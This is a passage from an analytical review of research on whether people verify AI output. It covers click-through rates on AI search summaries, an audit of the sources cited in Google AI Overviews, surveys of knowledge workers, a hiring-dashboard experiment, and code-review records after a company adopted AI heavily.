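| Pew Research Center | Observed | Visits to result pages with a summary | The next page is one of the first three cited sources | 1% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Observed | Searches with an overview | At least one click on any unpaid link to another website | 28% |
| Reuters Institute | Stated | People who saw an AI search answer in the past week | "Always" or "often" clicking through | 33% |
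| The Decoder | Stated | All respondents | "Always" or "often" clicking from chatbots to sources | 4% |
| Reeves | Stated | ChatGPT users | Clicking through to links | About 25% |

In the six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more rather than to validate the answer, or that people who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them. It is also possible that enthusiastic users answer both survey questions favourably.

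Agarwal and Sen found the opposite, that trusting people clicked less. Both results may be right, because they observed all unpaid clicks, while the survey asked about links in AI answers. But to infer trust from clicks, a researcher has to know in advance whether more clicks mean more trust or less.

### Doubt without clicks

Many searches have so little at stake that even a sceptical user has no reason to check the answer. heise online's *Google's AI search* reports that Google concedes that someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may not click on anything. By the rule for single checks, a user who thinks the date has a 20% chance of being wrong should still skip a one-minute check if a wrong date would waste less than five minutes of her time.

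Other users already know roughly what the answer should be. Someone who half remembers that a film came out in 2019 and reads the same year in the summary has checked it against her own memory, and she would have noticed if the summary gave 2009. Tracking apps and browser extensions cannot record this check.

People can also verify an answer somewhere else. Respondents told the Reuters Institute that they often treated an AI answer as a first pass and then looked at another source, especially on health or politics. Pew's categories count a new Google search as continuing to search, whether the person is checking the answer or moving to another topic. In a 2026 field experiment, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University sent some people's Google searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends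 Less Clicks* reports that these people clicked fewer websites but were more likely to use a rival search engine. Some may have wanted a second opinion, and others may have disliked AI Mode.

Finally, people who doubt an answer may give up. Pew found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These figures don't separate satisfied users who found what they wanted from frustrated users who didn't believe the summary.

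Users can doubt many more answers than they check by clicking on a source. In an invented example, a search engine gives 1,000 AI answers and users doubt 300 of them. They click on a cited source for 5% of the doubted answers, search again for 30% and leave in the other cases. They never click on a source for an answer they believe. Users therefore click on a source for only 15 of the 1,000 answers, although they doubt 300.

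| What the user does | Doubted answers | Believed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a cited source | 15 | 0 |
| Searches again to check | 90 | 0 |
| Leaves without checking | 195 | 700 |

The click rate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, although users doubted 30% of the answers. Scoring trust as 1 minus the click rate would give 0.985. Counting the new searches as checks would raise the checking rate to 10.5%, still only about a third of the rate of doubt.

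The click rate can also change while doubt stays the same. In 2026 Google began to place links next to the sentences they support instead of grouping them at the end. If this led users in the example to click on a source for 10% of doubted answers instead of 5%, the click rate would double to 3%, and the observer would wrongly conclude that trust had fallen. If users also came to doubt only half as many answers (150), the click rate would stay at 1.5%.

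In reality, people also click on sources for answers they believe. If they did so for just 2% of the 700 believed answers, that would add 14 clicks, and nearly half of all clicks would come from people who believed the answer.

### How often the sources support the answer

Whether people click on sources too rarely depends partly on what they would find there. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into separate factual claims and compare 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages.

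The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, at least in general terms. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. Because a typical overview contained about a dozen claims, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

The model's verdicts seem fairly reliable, since two human annotators who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 98 after settling their differences. A bigger problem is that the researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The model also wrongly marked some weather forecasts as unsupported because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

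The audit measures what a person could discover by opening the sources. It doesn't measure how often the overviews mislead people, because an unsupported claim may still be true and a source can be wrong. It also covers only trending queries, half of them about sport, so the rates may differ for the questions people usually ask.

With these reservations, the figures give a rough idea of when a click is worthwhile. Suppose a user needs one claim from an overview, and opening the right source takes a minute and exposes 80% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake would lose her more than about 46 minutes, assuming only the contradicted claims (2.7%) are errors, or more than about 11 minutes if all the unsupported claims (11.0%) are. By either standard, she can reasonably skip the check for a film's release date, but not for the dose of a medicine. Health was the most reliable category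 in the audit, with support for 94.8% of claims, but the harm from a mistake there can far outweigh the difference in reliability.

A minute may also be too little, because the median overview cited eight sources, and a user who suspects that none of them mentions a claim has to open all eight to be sure. The reputation of the cited websites is a poor substitute for opening them, since Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

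A click rate of 1% could be close to ideal or dangerously low, depending on which answers people check. If one answer in a hundred concerns something like a medicine, and people open the sources for exactly those answers, they are checking sensibly. But the rate could also be 1% if people mainly checked answers about sport and celebrity news and accepted medical answers without opening the sources. To judge whether everyday users check enough, researchers would need click rates broken down by topic and by how serious a mistake would be.

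## Knowledge workers: confidence and the verification of AI output

People also use AI at work, where an unchecked mistake can reach a client, a patient or a court. Knowledge workers, who mainly handle information, often know enough about a task to spot an error and are responsible for the result. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked such workers when they think critically about an AI tool's output, and compared the answers with three kinds of confidence.

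### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The survey covered 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly three quarters were under 35. Each described three real tasks. Where possible, one involved creating something, one looking for or working with information, and one seeking advice. This produced 936 usable examples.

For each example, participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and they answered yes for 555 examples (59%). They also rated how much more or less effort six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, had taken with AI than they would have without it. They rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output in the course of normal work.

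Lee and colleagues estimated how each kind of confidence was related to the odds of answering yes, holding the other two constant. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a person who would otherwise have a 60% chance of answering yes.

| One more point of confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Halved | 43% |
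| One's own ability to do the task | 1.30 times as high | 66% |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 1.36 times as high | 67% |

The three associations nearly cancel out. Someone who is a point more confident in all three respects has a 57% chance of answering yes, almost the same as before. A survey that asked only how confident people felt when working with AI could therefore find no relation between confidence and critical thinking, even though each of the three kinds of confidence is related to it.

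Participants' general trust in generative AI, measured with a six-item questionnaire, did not predict whether they had thought critically about a task (coefficient −0.01). In Merritt and colleagues' survey of intended monitoring, general trust was also a weaker predictor than expectations of performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI varies from task to task, and that the task ratings already capture what general trust could have explained. Someone may trust ChatGPT to correct grammar but not to cite case law, and a single trust score would average the two.

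### Why each kind of confidence matters

Confidence in the AI is the closest of the three to trust. People who think a tool can do a task expect fewer errors from it, so this result supports premise 1, that people check more when they expect more errors.

Confidence in one's ability to evaluate an output is confidence that one would recognise an error when checking. A check is worth less to someone who is unlikely to recognise an error, according to the rule for when a single check is worthwhile. One participant explained that with unfamiliar topics such as translation, "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer". Someone in this position may seriously doubt an output and still not check it.

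Being able to do a task is different from being able to evaluate the result. A reader can tell that a translation into her native language is clumsy without knowing the original language. But someone who could have done the work herself can compare the output with what she would have produced. A participant who chooses music for concerts noticed that the AI's suggestions were too American for his circumstances, which someone new to the job might have missed. Skilled people may also hold the output to a higher standard, and they can more easily discard it and do the task themselves.

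Two employees who are equally confident in the AI may therefore check its work to different degrees because only one of them knows the subject. This violates premise 2, and here judging trust by checking would make the less skilled employee look more trusting. The survey can't establish that confidence causes any of these differences. People rated their confidence after doing the task, so what they found when they checked may have changed their ratings, as in the chatbot experiments.

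### What people can report about their own effort

Participants could answer yes to the question about critical thinking without having checked the output. Lee and colleagues introduced the concept with examples such as verifying code or checking the tone of an email, and participants applied it broadly. Of the 319 participants, 125 described testing the output against objective criteria, such as whether a program ran without errors, and 114 compared it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 described looking up the sources that the AI had cited. Another 30 mentioned writing or revising their prompts, which happens before there is output to check. These counts cover only what people chose to write about, so the true numbers may be higher.

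The effort ratings are harder to interpret. Participants rated evaluation as less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where they considered it relevant, and as more effort in 16%. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean that people thought just as much with the AI's help, that they left the thinking to the AI, or that they thought less. Participants might also have confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. The researchers noticed this in some answers, often when the participant was satisfied with the output.

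Self-reports can show that a task felt easier and reveal reasons that logs don't record, such as a deadline or doubt about one's own grammar. But like the surveys of source-clicking, they are poor evidence of how many checks someone made.

### Recorded checks in personnel selection

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recorded how people checked an AI system's assessments of job applicants. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two vacancies, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard. Its first page summarised how suitable each applicant was. Further pages detailed each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and a last set of pages contained transcripts of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

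The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise an Austrian academic title. Participants could find these errors only on individual applicants' pages, so someone who stayed on the first page had not verified anything. The software recorded the time spent, clicks and number of pages viewed at each level.

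Participants with more recorded checks of the applicants' details made more correct choices (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49). The correlations were weaker for checks of the chatbot transcripts (0.12 to 0.23), which were not needed to find the errors. As in the AutoCAMS experiments, which information people opened mattered as well as how much they opened.

A random third of the participants had read a warning that similar systems make errors. In the first task, they opened 15.2 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8.3 in the control group, but they did not choose significantly better in either task. This weakens the case that more checks caused the better choices. Another possible explanation is that conscientious people both check more and choose more carefully. But the control group already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room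 for improvement. The researchers told another third that they were legally responsible for the decision, and this group neither checked more nor chose better.

The measures of checking also conflicted. In the first task, the warned group spent about half as long as the control group on the applicants' overview pages (121 seconds against 234) but opened more of the detailed pages behind them. The difference in time may be due to chance, but someone who measured only time would have concluded that the warning made people check less.

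The experiment also allows a rough comparison of self-reports with recorded checks. At the end, participants rated four statements about their decisions. Two concerned whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking them. The other two concerned choosing the best applicants. The combined score for all four correlated only weakly with the recorded checks (0.05 to 0.23). The statements about choosing applicants may have weakened the correlation, but people who gave themselves a high score had often checked no more than others. The warned group rated its decisions higher than the control group rated its own, although its decisions were no better.

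The results from Kupfer and colleagues show that recorded checks can be related to the quality of decisions. The study did not ask about trust in the dashboard, so it gives no evidence that people who made fewer checks trusted it more.

### Unevaluated output at work

Surveys suggest that many workers use AI output without evaluating it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). KPMG (2025) reports that 66% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work due to AI. Only 46% of people were willing to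 trust AI systems.

These figures probably don't describe the same people, because the first two concern AI at work and the third concerns people in general, including those who never use it. If they did, at least 20% would have relied on unevaluated output without being willing to trust AI. The 66% also doesn't distinguish between someone who once copied an unchecked meeting summary and someone who submits unchecked legal advice every day.

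The number of reported mistakes also depends partly on checking, because someone who never evaluates AI output may not know of any mistakes to report. In the Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), a smaller share of workers than globally had relied on AI output without evaluating it (57%), but a slightly larger share had made mistakes due to AI (59%). Australian workers may use AI for harder tasks, or they may check more and so notice more of their mistakes.

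### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of checking. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it, approve it or reject it before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

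Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI explained only part of this rise. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

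The total number of pull requests rose even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

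Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to the reviewers' work.

| Human review | Of 100 earlier pull requests | Of the 310 that took their place |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of them. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each change had less time per line.

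The records show that comments per change fell and that more changes had no human reviewer. Like the approvals that coding agents ask for, they do not measure how carefully people read what they approved.

### What stable merge and revert rates can prove

A decline in review might have let more defective code through. To look for signs of this, He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that developers merged and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of reverts declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

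The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who stop reading changes find fewer reasons to reject them. Reverts are better evidence, but they include only the defects that somebody noticed and chose to undo. In an invented example, 4 of every 100 changes are defective. Reviewers catch 2, and developers later find and revert 1, which leaves 1 in the program. If reviewers become less careful and catch only 1 of the 4, and developers still revert only 1, the revert rate stays at 1% but 2 defects are left in the program.

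He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out hidden problems such as code that is harder to maintain. The rates may have stayed stable as human review declined because AI-written code needed less review, because the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because the defects had not come to light by April 2026.

### Do reviewers check AI-written code less?

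If trust in AI explained the decline, reviewers should have cut back most on AI-written changes. He and colleagues compared changes labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, controlling for the size of the change. After the mandate, the AI-written changes were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

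This is evidence against the idea that reviewers at this company approved AI-written code without careful checking because they trusted it more than their colleagues' code. The comparison is limited because developers may have used AI for different kinds of changes, and reviewers who saw mostly AI-written code may have started reviewing all code the same way.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations. AI-written pull requests were less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The gap may therefore come from a few prolific contributors whose changes are seldom reviewed. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable AI involvement.

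Records from open-source projects appear to conflict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. The first figure is a share of all pull requests, while the second describes the typical project, which may explain part of the difference. If nine projects each merge 10 pull requests and review them all, while a tenth merges 900 and reviews none, 91% of all pull requests have no review, although the typical project reviews everything.

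The projects that did skip reviews seemed to do so selectively. They merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* interprets this as a choice based on perceived risk. Faulty tests can do less immediate harm than faulty bug fixes, so a reviewer who expects the same number of errors in both could sensibly check only the bug fixes. Reviewers may also expect agents to make fewer errors in tests, and the records don't show which reason applied.

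Merge speed is no better a measure of trust. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human-written ones, but also commented more on those from four of the five agents studied. The agents may have had smaller, more clearly defined tasks, so reviewers could discuss the changes in detail and still merge them quickly.

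### Confidence, time, ability or overtrust

Checking less is reasonable when confidence is warranted. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT for the same simple job many times and had found it dependable. Others, 55 of the 319, said that a task such as a social media post was too trivial to need critical thought. But Lee and colleagues did not independently assess the outputs, so the survey cannot show whose confidence was justified. The stable revert rate at the software company is consistent with warranted confidence but does not prove it, as the invented example shows.

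Time pressure fits the company's records better. The typical reviewer kept leaving comments on about three reviews a month while the number of changes waiting for review kept rising, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading. Time pressure also explains why AI-written and other changes fared alike. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 people mentioned a lack of time. One, who worked in sales, said he "must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Lowering his quota would probably get him to check more without changing his opinion of the AI.

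Late in the study, the company also began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes never reached a person who could have chosen to check them. The lack of human review in these cases may reflect managers' confidence in the automated reviewer or the need to clear a backlog, but it is not evidence of any individual reviewer's trust. Even when a person did review a change, an automated review had often come first, which gave them less reason to look closely. Developers may also supervise an agent while it works, by approving or interrupting its actions, and leave no trace of this in the pull request.

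Inability to verify the AI's answers was a common problem in the survey. Fifty-eight people described barriers to inspecting the answers, and 72 had trouble improving an answer even after finding fault with it. The positive association between confidence in evaluating answers and critical thinking is consistent with this. The company's records contain no comparable measure. Reviewers spent more time and left more comments on AI-written changes, which could equally mean that they found the changes harder to understand or that they were more careful with them.

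Trust and reliance were the most common obstacle to critical thinking in the survey, mentioned by 83 people. Some seem to have trusted too much, including one who believed that generative AI's information was always truthful. But the category also includes people who accepted the output because they doubted their own ability to do things like check grammar or write a legal letter. Self-doubt may have had the opposite effect on the sleep-deprived AutoCAMS students, who checked more.

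Researchers can't call any of this overtrust without knowing both how many errors people expect and how many there are, and none of these studies measured both. At a software company, reviewers could estimate the chance of a serious defect in a sample of changes before reading them, and independent experts could then examine the same changes thoroughly. If reviewers expect defects in 2% of the changes and the experts find them in 6%, the reviewers trust the code too much. If they expect 6% and still approve changes unread because 40 more are waiting, they need fewer changes to review, and a warning about AI would not solve the problem.
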